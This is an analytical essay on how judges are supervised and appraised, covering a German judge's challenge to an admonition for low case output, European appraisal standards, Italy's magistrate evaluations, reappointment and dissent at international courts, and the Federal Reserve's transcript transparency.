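Thomas Schulte-Kellinghaus joined the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe, an appeals court, in 2002. On 26 January 2012 the court's president formally admonished him for closing too few cases. *Eine Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen den Bundesgerichtshof* ("A constitutional complaint against the Federal Court of Justice") is his own account, so it gives one side, though it quotes the other side's letters and the judgments against him.

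From 2008 to 2011 the judge closed 186 appeals, 63.7% of the court's average of 291.9. The court's president told him to reach the average in future.

According to the Library of Congress' *Slow or Just Diligent?* (2019), both sides accepted that he worked as many hours as his colleagues. His figures therefore mean that he spent about 57% longer on each appeal. Random variation in the cases he received is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the standard deviation of the time an appeal needs equalled its mean, the average over 186 appeals would typically differ by only about 7% by chance. However, his panel might have had harder cases than others.

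The president was concerned about the parties waiting for decisions. The admonition said that the judge's output was sometimes below that of part-time judges and infringed the parties' right to a speedy trial. In a later brief, the president argued that the number of judges the legislature funds and the number of incoming cases together set a binding standard for how many cases each judge must finish. This argument has some force, because if every judge took 57% longer per appeal, the court would need 57% more judges to keep up, and the legislature had not funded them.

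Schulte-Kellinghaus replied that his pace followed from how he understood the law. He didn't claim to be more careful than his colleagues. German judges must decide according to their own conviction of what the law requires. If that takes longer, he argued, the judge has to spend the time, and the legislature, which decides how many judges to employ, is responsible for the delay. The right to a timely decision binds the state as a whole, so it gives a court president no power to make one judge examine fewer questions.

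He also asked his critics how he could close more cases without changing how he applied the law. By his account, nobody answered in eight years.

That point is strong but not conclusive. To reach the average in the same hours, he would have had to spend about 36% less time on each case, and some of that time may have gone into writing more than the parties needed. As a sign of hard work, he mentions that his panel published more decisions from 2012 to 2017 than any other civil panel at the court, and that he had drafted or written over 90% of them. A court president could equally see them as a sign that he was writing for law journals while other parties waited, although publication is also evidence that lawyers found the decisions useful.

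### Eight years of rulings

Germany has special service courts for disputes between judges and those who supervise them. The highest is a panel of the Federal Court of Justice.

| Date | Court | Decision on the admonition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Service court, Karlsruhe | Upheld |
| April 2015 | Appeal service court, Stuttgart | Upheld |
| September 2017 | Federal service court | Sent back, because it was unclear how the president had calculated the average |
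| March 2018 | Constitutional Court | First complaint not accepted, because the case was still going on |
| May 2019 | Appeal service court, Stuttgart | Upheld again |
| May 2020 | Federal service court | Upheld |

He took the 2020 judgment to the Constitutional Court in a second complaint.

He did win one related dispute in 2012. The president had also accused him, in a memo, of leaving urgent cases untouched. The Karlsruhe service court found no such case in the files it examined, and noted that the president had never named one. The president had apparently inferred the neglect from the judge's low numbers.

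### Where German law draws the line

Section 26 of the German Judiciary Act allows supervision of judges only to the extent that it does not impair their independence. Within that limit, a supervisor may object when a judge handles official business improperly and urge the judge to handle it properly and without delay.

The federal service court divides judges' work in two. The Dienstgericht des Bundes' *RiZ (R) 1/22* (2023) gives the current version of the test:

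- **Protected core:** finding the law, along with the decisions about facts and procedure that serve it. A supervisor must stay out unless the judge has made an obvious mistake, beyond any doubt.
- **Outer order:** the orderly running of business, the outward form of the work, and matters equally remote from deciding cases. Supervision is allowed here.

Criticism of a judge is unlawful if it amounts to a direct or indirect instruction about how to proceed or decide. It must also not put psychological pressure on the judge, and it is forbidden if it could lead the judge to decide differently on procedure or substance.

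The court has a more specific rule for output. A president may point out a backlog and tell a judge to work faster, because that asks the judge to change working methods, not to decide in a certain way. But a president may not demand, even indirectly, more work than judges in general could still handle properly. In the 2020 judgment, the court applied this rule and found the admonition permissible.

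The two tests are hard to reconcile. Rereading the file, calling another witness and holding a hearing are decisions about procedure, and they all take time. A judge told to close 50% more cases will probably take fewer of these steps, so pressure on speed can affect the protected core even if nobody mentions a particular case. The service court answered in 2017 that low output might have causes other than slowness or unusual care. That is true of many judges, and checking for disorganisation or short hours is reasonable. But the answer is less persuasive for a judge whose hours nobody disputed and to whom nobody had suggested a better method.

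The 2023 case shows how fine the distinction can be between describing a judge's work and telling him to change it. A local judge had served a nine-month trial period at the same Karlsruhe court. His appraisal noted that he had sparingly used the option to decide without a hearing, and concluded that he only partly met the court's requirements. He argued that the comment on hearings would influence his future decisions. The appeal service court found that it described what he had done without instructing him to change, and the federal court rejected his appeal. Even so, an ambitious judge would surely take such a comment as a reason to decide more cases without a hearing.

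Nobody disputes that supervisors may act against judges who refuse to work. In *RiSt 1/21* (2023), Germany's federal service court (Dienstgericht des Bundes) removed a judge from office after he had refused to work for years. Schulte-Kellinghaus himself accepted that a president could admonish a judge who worked too few hours, refused to handle a particular case or arbitrarily ignored a statutory deadline. He also saw little wrong with fairly reporting a judge's numbers in an appraisal without demanding a change, but he objected to ordering judges to meet the average.

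### The average of one's colleagues

A peer average is attractive because it adjusts automatically when cases get harder for everyone, and it shows that the workload is possible, since colleagues are managing it. Without any comparison, a supervisor would have only an impression of who was slow.

However, even in a good group, some judges are below average unless all perform equally. If a supervisor makes the average compulsory, it rises as the slower judges speed up to meet it, which a fixed minimum would not do. Imagine five judges who close 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 cases a year. The average is 72, and three of them fall short. If those three speed up to exactly 72, the average rises to 79.2 and they fall short again. When they reach 79.2, it rises to 83.5, and the judge with 80 cases is now too slow as well. If this continues for long enough, everyone has to match the fastest judge.

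The average also doesn't show whether the colleagues are doing the job well. Schulte-Kellinghaus never denied that they were, but they worked under the same pressure to finish cases. In BVerfG's *2 BvR 661/16* (2016), the Constitutional Court observed that assessing judges largely by quantity encourages them to finish quickly and accept defects in content, and that supposedly objective average handling times are not a sufficient guide to the time a judge needs. Schulte-Kellinghaus quotes both passages, but they come from a decision on the unsuccessful complaint of a judge convicted of deliberately misapplying the law, not from a ruling on what a president may demand. Still, if the pressure has made everyone hastier, the average will reflect that, much as the average removal rate among US immigration judges changed once they had a quota.

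The judge argued that some judges at his court could finish four times as many cases as others in the same time, and the appeal service court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true. With differences that large, output 36% below average is not obviously abnormal. A supervisor would learn more from the whole distribution than from the average.

An Austrian service court looked at more than the number of cases a judge finished. According to JUSLINE's *DG/001/2018* (2019), a legal database's summary of the ruling, the judge had finished 13 to 19 cases a year. The court noted that these cases were very easy, that the written reasons averaged three pages, and that many other cases, possibly harder ones, were unfinished. It found the output far below average and below the minimum for a judge. The details support this conclusion much better than the count alone would, because they rule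 out the explanation that the judge was slow because the work was difficult.

The anonymous reading of sampled cases suggested earlier for immigration judges could also have shown how Schulte-Kellinghaus spent his extra time. If he spent it on questions that affected the result, the court had a staffing problem. If he spent it polishing the text, the president could have told him so and given him the concrete suggestion that Schulte-Kellinghaus said he never received.

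The Neue Richtervereinigung (2025), a German judges' association, wants to weaken supervisors' influence instead. It proposes that court presidents and ministries lose their control over judges' careers, and that all judges receive the same basic salary, with supplements that rise with age. Judges could then no longer earn promotion by closing more cases, but the courts would also lose a way to reward good work. Equal pay alone would have done little to help Schulte-Kellinghaus, because he saw the admonition as an implied threat of discipline.

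## Appraisal of judges by judges in Europe

The court president who admonished Schulte-Kellinghaus was also a judge. Some of the pressure on judges comes from inside the courts, so keeping politicians out of appraisal doesn't remove it all.

Three European bodies have written standards that try to deal with both kinds of pressure. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) consists of serving judges who advise the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) belongs to the same organisation and consists of experts appointed by member governments. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) brings together national judicial councils, which manage judges' careers in many countries. The standards are recommendations that states can ignore.

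### Who should appraise, and what they should leave alone

The main rule in CCJE's *Opinion N° 17 (2014) on the evaluation of judges' work* (2014) is that appraisal "should be undertaken mainly by judges", because judges whose promotion, pay or job depends on an appraisal may decide cases to please the appraisers. This danger is greatest when the appraisers are politicians or officials, so justice ministries should have no influence and outside professionals should only advise. The CCJE accepts that judges, including court presidents, can also put improper pressure on colleagues.

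ENCJ's *Development of Minimal Judicial Standards III* (2013) sets a looser standard. It recommends that the appraising body be independent of government and involve "a relevant number" of judges, and that a ministry not be the only appraiser.

All three bodies want appraisers to leave the merits of rulings to appeal courts. The CCJE tells them to look at the "methodology a judge applies" across all of the judge's work. The ENCJ fears that appraisal would otherwise become "an audit of the decisions". Programmes in US states use process criteria for much the same reason. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the evaluation of the quality of work of judges* (2025) come closer to appraising the merits, because their criteria include the use of "persuasive legal arguments". An appraiser who disagrees with a ruling will probably find its arguments less persuasive, so it is hard to apply this criterion without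 judging the merits.

The CCJE would ignore reversal rates unless the "number and manner" of the reversals clearly show that the judge doesn't know the law. The ENCJ explains that a successful appeal may only mean that a second judge took a different view of a hard question, and a still higher court might have disagreed with that judge. Trial judges might also stop developing the law if reversals counted against them. In practice, however, 13 countries gave reversals great importance in 2014, while France and Germany disregarded them unless they revealed grave mistakes. CEPEJ now includes reversal rates among its suggested criteria, provided appraisers study the reasons for each reversal.

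### The place of numbers

The CCJE allows appraisers to count cases but not to rely on the count alone, because doing so creates "false incentives". CEPEJ gives the example of judges who concentrate on easy cases and leave complex ones unsolved. It also warns against applying a court's statistics to an individual judge. Suppose one judge receives 500 cases and closes 450, while a colleague receives 200 and closes 210. The first judge's clearance rate is 90% and the second's is 105%, although the first closed more than twice as many cases.

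CEPEJ would compare judges only with others who do similar work. Judges who miss a target should be able to explain why, and appraisers should say whether they accept the explanation. Under that rule, the president in Karlsruhe would have had to respond to Schulte-Kellinghaus's argument about how he applied the law.

The CCJE also opposes permanent rankings and results that consist only of points or percentages, because they give "a false impression of objectivity and certainty". It accepts a ranking of candidates for a particular post. Appraisal should not determine a judge's pay or pension, a rule that Spain's output bonus broke.

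### Discipline and the right to answer

The CCJE wants states to "clearly differentiate" appraisal from discipline. A bad appraisal alone should not normally lead to a permanent judge's dismissal, unless the judge is plainly unable or unwilling to meet a minimum standard. This protects security of tenure, since otherwise anyone who controlled appraisals could use them to remove judges. Where one judicial council handles both appraisal and discipline, the ENCJ wants a different department to do each.

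The separation between appraisal and discipline is often incomplete. CEPEJ received 48 replies from 26 countries to a questionnaire. Thirty-one respondents said that appraisers looked at disciplinary decisions, which the standards allow. But 15 said that an appraisal could lead to disciplinary measures. A judge who knows this has good reason to hide a problem that training might fix.

CEPEJ proposes adding informal help, such as peer review and mentoring, that has no formal consequences. Managers should stay out of it, and the results should remain confidential, so that judges can talk openly. Some Norwegian judges film hearings and discuss each other's body language and treatment of witnesses. In Austria, the judges' association started a voluntary project in which judges visit each other's hearings.

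For formal appraisals, the ENCJ says that a judge should be "a subject, not … an object of evaluation". The CCJE spells out what this requires:

- immediate access to the evidence
- a chance to comment, for example on a draft
- the right to ask for the replacement of an appraiser who might seem biased
- a challenge before an independent authority or a court.

The more an appraisal can harm a judge, the stronger these rights should be. According to about 85% of the replies to CEPEJ, judges could challenge their appraisal.

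These rights are fair, but they make it harder to give a bad appraisal than a good one. An appraiser who wants to fail a judge needs solid evidence and may have to defend the result in court, while nobody is likely to challenge a pass. Busy appraisers therefore have a reason to pass judges they have doubts about.

The CCJE also wants individual results kept confidential, because publication could discredit judges or expose them to attack. Alaska and Utah publish results so that voters can use them, but most European judges don't face voters.

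### Countries that do without formal appraisal

Twenty-four countries told the CCJE in 2014 that they appraised judges more or less formally. Nine had no formal system: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Denmark, Luxembourg and Switzerland considered individual appraisal incompatible with judicial independence. The CCJE's opinion leaves each state free to decide whether it needs a formal system. Judges from Norway and Luxembourg were on the working party that drafted it.

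Countries with formal appraisal systems also disagreed. Spain argued that paying judges partly by the number of cases they decided respected their independence, while assessing the quality of their work endangered it. France and Germany instead saw the danger in looking only at numbers.

Part of the difference comes from how judges' careers begin. British and Nordic judges usually join the bench after years as lawyers, when colleagues already know their work. France, Germany and Spain appoint many judges soon after their legal education, so they have more reason to check how those judges develop. But countries also change their policies, and by the time of CEPEJ's comparison Luxembourg was appraising judges every five years.

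None of the three documents contains evidence that formal appraisal improves judging. The standards are based on experience and on arguments about incentives, so it helps to look at a country that follows much of the model.

### How Italy appraises its magistrates

Italy has a formal appraisal system run largely by magistrates, who include prosecutors as well as judges. Magistrates undergo an appraisal every four years until the seventh, after 28 years of service, according to a report for ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts.

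*Le valutazioni di professionalità dei magistrati* ("The professional appraisals of magistrates") describes how Italy appraises its magistrates. The head of the court or prosecutor's office writes a report, and a local judicial council adds an opinion. The national council, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), then decides. The result is "positive" if the magistrate is adequate on every criterion, "non-positive" if the magistrate falls short on some, and "negative" if there is a serious failing. A magistrate who receives two negative results in a row is dismissed.

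Very few magistrates fail. The table combines figures for 2008–2013 from Blitz Quotidiano's *145 magistrati bocciati perché pigri o poco capaci* with figures that the justice minister, Nordio (2025), gave to parliament in *Interrogazione a risposta scritta n. 4-06149 del dep. Enrico Costa*.

| Period | Appraisals | Non-positive | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 9,535 | 114 | 31 | 98.5% |
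| 2021–October 2025 | 9,797 | 28 | 51 | 99.2% |

Negative results became more common, but non-positive ones fell by three-quarters. The CSM still fails a few magistrates, but it now almost never gives the middle result, "non-positive", which would tell a magistrate that part of their work needs to improve.

A 99% pass rate doesn't prove that the CSM is too lenient, because magistrates have to pass a competitive examination before they are appointed and need only be adequate to pass the appraisal. The rate also looks less extreme over a career. If each of seven appraisals carried an independent 0.8% risk of an unfavourable result, about 5.5% of magistrates would get at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the same people may fail more than once.

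Disciplinary cases offer a rough comparison with appraisals. CSM's *Analisi statistica delle sentenze* counts 82 convictions in 199 disciplinary rulings between February 2023 and December 2025. From the start of 2023 to October 2025, only 48 appraisals were unfavourable. Misconduct can have little to do with ability, so the two figures need not match. But the convictions show that the council will find against magistrates when it has a specific charge and evidence to consider.

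Appraisers often have weaker evidence. *Note de iure condito e de iure condendo sulla valutazione di professionalità* ("Notes on the present and future law of professional appraisal") points out that appraisers' main sources are the office head's report and the magistrate's own account. Both are opinions of the magistrate's work rather than proof of its quality.

In *Assessing the Professional Evaluation of Italian Judges and Prosecutors*, Cavallini, Ferrari and Vinceti (2026) studied recent appraisal decisions and found almost no unfavourable results. They concluded that this suggests the system fails as a tool for accountability or growth. The case is stronger for growth, because magistrates learn very little from a result that almost everyone gets. Judging accountability would require an independent estimate of how many magistrates do poor work.

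### The dispute over the magistrate's file

Italy changed its system with a 2022 law, and the government set out the details in 2024. Each magistrate now has a file containing yearly statistics, samples of work, and records of delays and of serious anomalies in how later courts ruled on the magistrate's decisions. Magistrates who receive a positive appraisal are also graded fair, good or excellent on how well they organise their work. Lawyers on the local councils gained a vote on appraisals, according to the Scuola Superiore della Magistratura, the national training school for magistrates. That seems compatible with CEPEJ's view that outsiders should only advise, since the CSM makes the final decision.

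The national magistrates' association went on strike against the reform in May 2022. It objected that keeping a file on how each decision fared in the higher courts would encourage conformity, because the safest way for judges to avoid reversals on their record is to follow those courts. A judge who decided a new legal question, or departed from a precedent they thought was wrong, would take a personal risk. Fewer magistrates joined the strike than had joined some earlier ones, which suggests the profession was divided.

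Supporters replied that a system that passes almost everyone cannot identify merit or poor work. Enrico Costa, the member of parliament who asked for Nordio's figures, was a leading advocate of the file. Daily Compass' *Nuova offensiva giudiziaria toghe in campagna elettorale per il referendum* reports that many people see those figures as the most tangible proof that magistrates' careers need reform.

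The CSM's criteria partly address the association's objection. According to 9colonne's *Judicial reform a report card for Italy's magistrates*, an anomaly is serious only if higher courts annul or change more than two-thirds of a magistrate's rulings. Most judges are presumably far below that, so one more reversal would make no difference to them.

If the rate covers only appealed rulings, a judge with few appeals could still cross the threshold by chance. Suppose higher courts change 40% of appealed rulings. An average judge with three appeals has a 6.4% chance of having all three rulings changed and crossing the threshold. With 30 appeals, the chance of crossing it is below one in a thousand. A percentage also leaves out the "manner" of the reversals, which the CCJE considers as important as their number.

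The association's worry about the file is more convincing than its worry about the threshold. A head of office who can see every reversal may form a view of a judge long before the reversal rate reaches two-thirds, and that view can affect the report.

Italy has had less success with output standards. *Valutazioni di professionalità e standard medi* ("Professional appraisals and average standards") describes a working group that analysed thousands of records to find out how much work judges in different fields normally do. In July 2014 the CSM accepted that appraisers could use the method. But after the 2022 law, the training school reported that output standards could not yet apply because some data were unavailable.

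### Leniency and factions

CEPEJ found that appraisers in several countries put "almost everyone" in the top group, including judges with room for improvement. It warns that this demotivates judges. In Belgium, a court's judges elect two colleagues to help the president with appraisals, and CEPEJ's experts thought such an arrangement could turn appraisal into a formality. Colleagues may work together for decades, and an appraiser may later need the support of the judges they appraised. Most respondents (62%) said that appraisers received no special training, which makes it harder for them to justify an unfavourable result.

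Appraisal by peers protects judges from ministers, but the peers have reasons to be lenient with each other. It also gives power to whoever organises the appraisals.

In Italy, magistrates choose two-thirds of the elected members of the judicial council (CSM), and parliament chooses the rest. The magistrates' association contains factions with different political leanings. *Councils of the Judiciary and Judges' Perceptions of Respect to Their Independence* (Castillo Ortiz, 2017) cites research which found that hardly any magistrate could win a seat without a faction's support. In 2019, investigators' recordings revealed council members and politicians discussing who should become Rome's chief prosecutor.

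That scandal concerned appointments rather than appraisals, but lenient appraisals may make factions more powerful. If nearly every candidate for a senior post has the same faultless record, the appraisals can't help the council to choose, and loyalty to a faction can count for more. The new grades could help, unless appraisers rate almost everyone excellent.

### How judges see their own councils

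Castillo Ortiz used a 2014–15 ENCJ survey of 5,878 judges. One question was whether the judicial council had respected their independence during the previous two years. The share who said it had not was 3% in Belgium, Denmark and Poland, 10% in Italy, 15% in Bulgaria, 21% in Portugal and 36% in Spain.

The judicial councils of Italy and Spain both had wide powers, and in both countries about a tenth of judges thought that judges' associations failed to respect their independence. The main difference in Castillo Ortiz's analysis is that parliament chose the members of Spain's council, while magistrates elected most of Italy's. This suggests that judges mind political control more than control by factions of their own profession.

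The evidence is thin, however. Judges chose whether to respond, and only 3% did so in Portugal. Castillo Ortiz needed a separate combination of causes for each of the four countries with the most discontent, so the analysis is more a description of those countries than an explanation. Northern Ireland doesn't fit, because 10% of its judges were also dissatisfied even though their council had few powers and politicians didn't choose its members. The question also covered everything a council does, so some Spanish judges may have been thinking of output targets rather than who appointed the council.

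A larger survey in 2025, with 19,136 judges from 30 countries, found that judges generally rated their independence highly, but more of them than before reported inappropriate pressure from production targets (ENCJ, 2025). The European Association of Judges' *ENCJ adopts Declaration of Riga* lists appointments and promotions as a continuing concern, especially for supreme courts. Judicial councils decide many of these, so keeping ministers out has not settled judges' worries about their careers.

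### Proposals to change who judges whom

Italy's criminal lawyers' union, the Unione delle Camere Penali Italiane, argues in *Dove dobbiamo arrivare* (2026) that the local councils and the CSM should have separate sections for appraising judges and prosecutors. At present, prosecutors on these councils help to appraise judges who may have ruled against their colleagues. Separate sections would remove that conflict of interest, but each group would still appraise its own members and have the same reasons to be lenient.

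*Innovating Judicial Performance Evaluations* (Vinceti, 2024) suggests borrowing blind peer review from academic journals. If reviewers from another region read a judge's decisions without knowing who wrote them, friendship and faction would have much less influence on the appraisal. Reviewers might still recognise a well-known case, and they would need to assess the reasoning without marking down results they disliked. Written decisions also don't show how a judge treats people in court, so someone would still have to watch hearings.

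## Published dissents and reappointment at Europe's international courts

Some international courts keep each judge's vote secret, which makes it harder for governments to punish judges for their rulings. Blind review would instead hide a judge's name from the colleagues who appraise their work.

The EU's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law. Each member state nominates one judge for a six-year term and can nominate the same judge again. The judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment, without publishing dissents or the vote count.

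The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It also has one judge per member state, but since Protocol 14 took effect in June 2010, judges have served a single nine-year term. Judges who disagree with a ruling can publish signed opinions. These opinions show which side a judge took, whereas the scores published by Utah and Alaska mostly describe how a judge handles cases.

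During the negotiations that created the Luxembourg court in 1951, the Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, objected that short renewable terms would leave judges dependent on ministers' goodwill, but his objection failed. The Dutch delegation raised the possibility of published dissents, which the negotiators also rejected. The French then proposed the post of advocate general, who publishes a signed opinion on a case before the judges decide it but has no vote.

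### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can have at most two of these three things in full:

- **Independence:** judges decide cases on the facts and the law.
- **Accountability:** governments can refuse to give a judge another term.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can see what position each judge took.

If a government can see a judge's votes and refuse another term, a judge who wants to stay has a reason to please it, which puts judicial independence at risk. A court can remove that reason by hiding the votes or by ending reappointment.

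Dunoff and Pollack relied partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges at four courts, but did not treat them as a representative sample. They claimed only that visible votes and renewable terms together pose a systematic threat to independence, though individual judges can still resist it.

The argument can be written as a simple product:

pressure = p × r × V

Here p is the chance that the government learns how the judge voted, r is how much an unwelcome vote lowers the judge's chance of another term, and V is how much the judge wants that term. If any of the three is zero, so is the pressure. Luxembourg's secrecy lowers p, while Strasbourg's single term makes r zero. A judge about to retire has a V close to zero under any rules. A court can also accept a little pressure in return for some of the other two values, so "at most two" is strictly true only at the extremes.

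| Court | Term | Individual positions | Value it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Public | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Independence |
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous | Transparency |

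Germany made a similar choice for its Constitutional Court in 1970, when parliament passed a law that allowed judges to publish dissents and limited them to a single 12-year term.

### How well each pair holds up

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, has both accountability and transparency. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that its judges favoured the states that appointed them. This fits the trilemma, but the judges may do so because they see disputes the way their compatriots do, rather than because they want another term. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a court that changed its rules on reappointment, as Strasbourg did.

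The Luxembourg court is supposed to be both independent and accountable, but its accountability is unusual. A government can decline to reappoint a judge, but it can't base that decision on the judge's votes if it doesn't know how the judge voted.

Governments do use other information. Hermansen and Naurin's *Shaping the Bench* (2025) covers every potential reappointment to the court and finds that governments consider a judge's ideology and likely influence on the case law. According to the project's web page, *Decision makers in the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU)*, a government is more likely to replace a judge when its economic preferences are further from those of the government that appointed the judge. Replacing judges on that basis changes who sits on the court, but gives a sitting judge little reason to vote differently, because judges can't change who appointed them.

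However, the court publishes each judge's role in a case, including who was responsible for drafting the judgment. In an earlier draft of *Shaping the bench*, Hermansen and Naurin point out that this could restore some accountability. A judge who wants another term might draft more cautiously, even though the vote stays secret.

Secrecy also protects judges less on a small panel. Suppose each judge is equally likely to vote for or against a government, independently of the others. If a panel of three rules against the government, there is a 75% chance that any given member voted against it. With 15 judges, the chance is about 60%. Judges who have discussed a case agree more often than they would if they voted independently, so a government can usually infer more than this about how each judge voted.

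The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body decided appeals in panels of three. In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Appellate Body member Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and objected to rulings from panels on which he had served. It did so even though he had signed no dissent and members' individual opinions were anonymous. By December 2019, after the United States had also blocked new appointments, the body had too few members to hear appeals.

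**Independence and transparency.** Combining the two, as Strasbourg has done since 2010, works only if governments have no other hold over judges. Stiansen raised the possibility of governments rewarding loyal judges with other prestigious posts in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly considered a draft resolution warning that the single term "may not have completely eliminated the leverage" of state authorities. A judge who leaves Strasbourg at 55 will probably need another job, and in many countries the government influences who gets the best ones.

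Secure tenure can also provoke governments to remove judges. Guim (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, observes that a government may find removing a judge with life tenure worth the political damage, but not attacking one who will soon leave. In 2004 Ecuador's Congress dismissed almost the whole Supreme Court, whose judges served indefinite terms. A nine-year term is a reasonable compromise because a hostile government can wait for it to end.

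Critics also questioned whether the three values are the right ones. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (de Búrca, 2017) reports that Gleider Hernández found the trilemma too American and proposed a fourth value, the collective authority of the court. Even if their own jobs were secure, judges might want a single judgment because they expect governments to obey a united court more readily. Luxembourg's secrecy would then serve a purpose that longer terms could not.

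### Strasbourg judges and their own governments

When a state is accused at the European Court of Human Rights, the judge from that state sits on the case. The judge's votes are public, so researchers can compare them with those of colleagues who heard the same evidence.

Erik Voeten's analysis of dissents, published in 2008 before the change to single terms, found no sign that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical loyalties. It found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party. The strongest pattern was that judges differed over how far the court should defer to states in general. Those views are partly a product of selection. *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* (Voeten, 2007) had already linked them to the governments that chose the judges.

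Judges may favour the government that nominated them because they hope for another term, or because the government picked someone who already agreed with it. *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* (Stiansen, 2021) separates these explanations by using the 2010 reform, which immediately ended reappointment, even for judges already on the court. Judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them fell significantly. Selection can't explain this change in sitting judges, because governments had chosen them before the reform. The result also suggests that other jobs were not a full substitute for reappointment as a reward, because otherwise ending reappointment would have made little difference.

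Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the reform judges found a violation in 80% of cases against other states but in only 68% of cases against their own. After the reform, the rates are 78% and 74% respectively. The gap has shrunk from 12 points to 4, so if nothing else narrowed it, the reform reduced favouritism by 8 points.

Even a change of that size would seldom alter a result. Strasbourg's ordinary chambers have seven judges, and one vote decides a case only when the other six split evenly. If each of those six independently finds a violation 80% of the time, they split evenly in about 8% of cases. An 8-point fall in favouritism would change the outcome of roughly one case in 150. The effect could be larger, because the national judge knows the country's law and can sway colleagues in the discussion.

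Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges published more separate opinions once they could not be reappointed. More of these opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges also became more likely to treat a violation as part of a systemic problem and to advise their own state on how to fix it.

This is weaker causal evidence than Stiansen's, because Protocol 14 also moved many simple cases to single judges and committees of three. That may have left the larger chambers with harder cases, which produce more disagreement. But harder cases don't obviously explain why judges turned their criticism on their own governments.

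### Central bankers who learned that people would read their words

Strasbourg judges publish their opinions but discuss cases in private. The closest evidence on what happens when experts' discussions become public comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, made up of governors in Washington and the heads of regional banks, sets interest rates.

Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Most members thought the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee then agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers therefore have verbatim records from both before and after members knew that outsiders would read them.

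The early transcripts show that formal votes can hide most disagreement from outsiders. In a 2005 study of Alan Greenspan's years as chairman, Ellen Meade found that members voiced disagreement over the interest rate about 30% of the time but officially dissented in only about 7.5% of votes.

Meade and David Stasavage then compared the discussions before and after 1993, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts. But Greenspan's reputation also grew during the 1990s, and members may have deferred to him more for that reason. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the transcripts from the effect of his reputation.

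Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to solve this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that publication should affect newer members more than it affects members with established reputations, because newer members have more to prove. If publication matters, the gap between newer and experienced members should change after 1993. Anything that affected everyone equally, such as a calmer economy, would cancel out.

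The researchers used an algorithm that groups words into topics when they tend to appear together. They used it to measure how many subjects each member covered and how closely the member kept to the chairman's subjects. Each meeting had two separate discussions, one about the state of the economy and one about what to do.

After 1993, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures in the economic discussion, which suggests that publication encouraged them to prepare better. In the policy discussion, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics, which suggests that it also encouraged them to conform.

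To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how much other members later took up the subjects a person had raised. Newer members gained influence, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but more influence over a conversation doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A member who reads out a well-researched statement may set the agenda and still keep quiet about a doubt. The comparison also can't rule out that newer members were simply more impressed by Greenspan's growing reputation.

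Most Federal Reserve committee members were at little risk of losing their jobs over a transcript that would appear five years later. They still changed how they spoke, presumably because they cared what readers would think. In the trilemma, visible votes do harm only when someone can refuse to reappoint the judge. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that concern for reputation alone can produce some conformity, at least when the record includes half-formed ideas. Judges can choose their words more carefully in a written dissent than committee members can when thinking aloud. That may be why judges in Strasbourg disagreed more openly under the single term, while committee members disagreed less openly when their transcripts would be published.

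### Showing a choice and showing its result

Prat had worked out part of the theory earlier, in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). He distinguished information about an expert's choices from information about their results. Showing the results gives experts a reason to choose well, but showing the choices can lead them to choose whatever looks most competent, even when they have evidence against it.

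A simplified example shows why. Suppose the probability of a recession is 40%. Half of forecasters are skilled and always see correctly whether one is coming. The other half do no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows which kind they are. If a forecaster sees signs of a recession, the probability of one rises to two-thirds, so an honest forecaster should predict it.

Now suppose an employer wants to know whether the forecaster is skilled. Skilled forecasters predict a recession 40% of the time and unskilled ones 50% of the time, so predicting one is a slight sign of being unskilled. The table gives the average probability the employer assigns to the forecaster being skilled, assuming the employer expects forecasters to be honest.

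| What the employer sees | If the forecaster predicts a recession | If the forecaster predicts no recession |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prediction | 44% | 55% |
| Only whether it was right | 44% | 22% |

A forecaster looks better by hiding the signs of a recession if the employer sees only the prediction. Reporting the signs honestly would look twice as good as hiding them if the employer instead saw only whether the prediction was right. Once every forecaster hides the signs, the employer gets worse advice and can no longer tell from the predictions who is skilled.

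In this example, an employer who saw both the prediction and the result would also get honest forecasts. But in Prat's full model, where the employer always sees the result, seeing the choice too can still cause conformity when one choice is more typical of skilled people.

The theory doesn't fit courts well, because later events rarely prove a judge right. Published votes therefore show how judges decided, but not whether they decided well. Interest-rate decisions are somewhat easier to assess, since five years later readers know what happened to the economy. But they still don't know what would have happened if the committee had followed a dissenting member's advice. Delaying publication of the votes protects members from immediate criticism but does little to show whose judgment was good.

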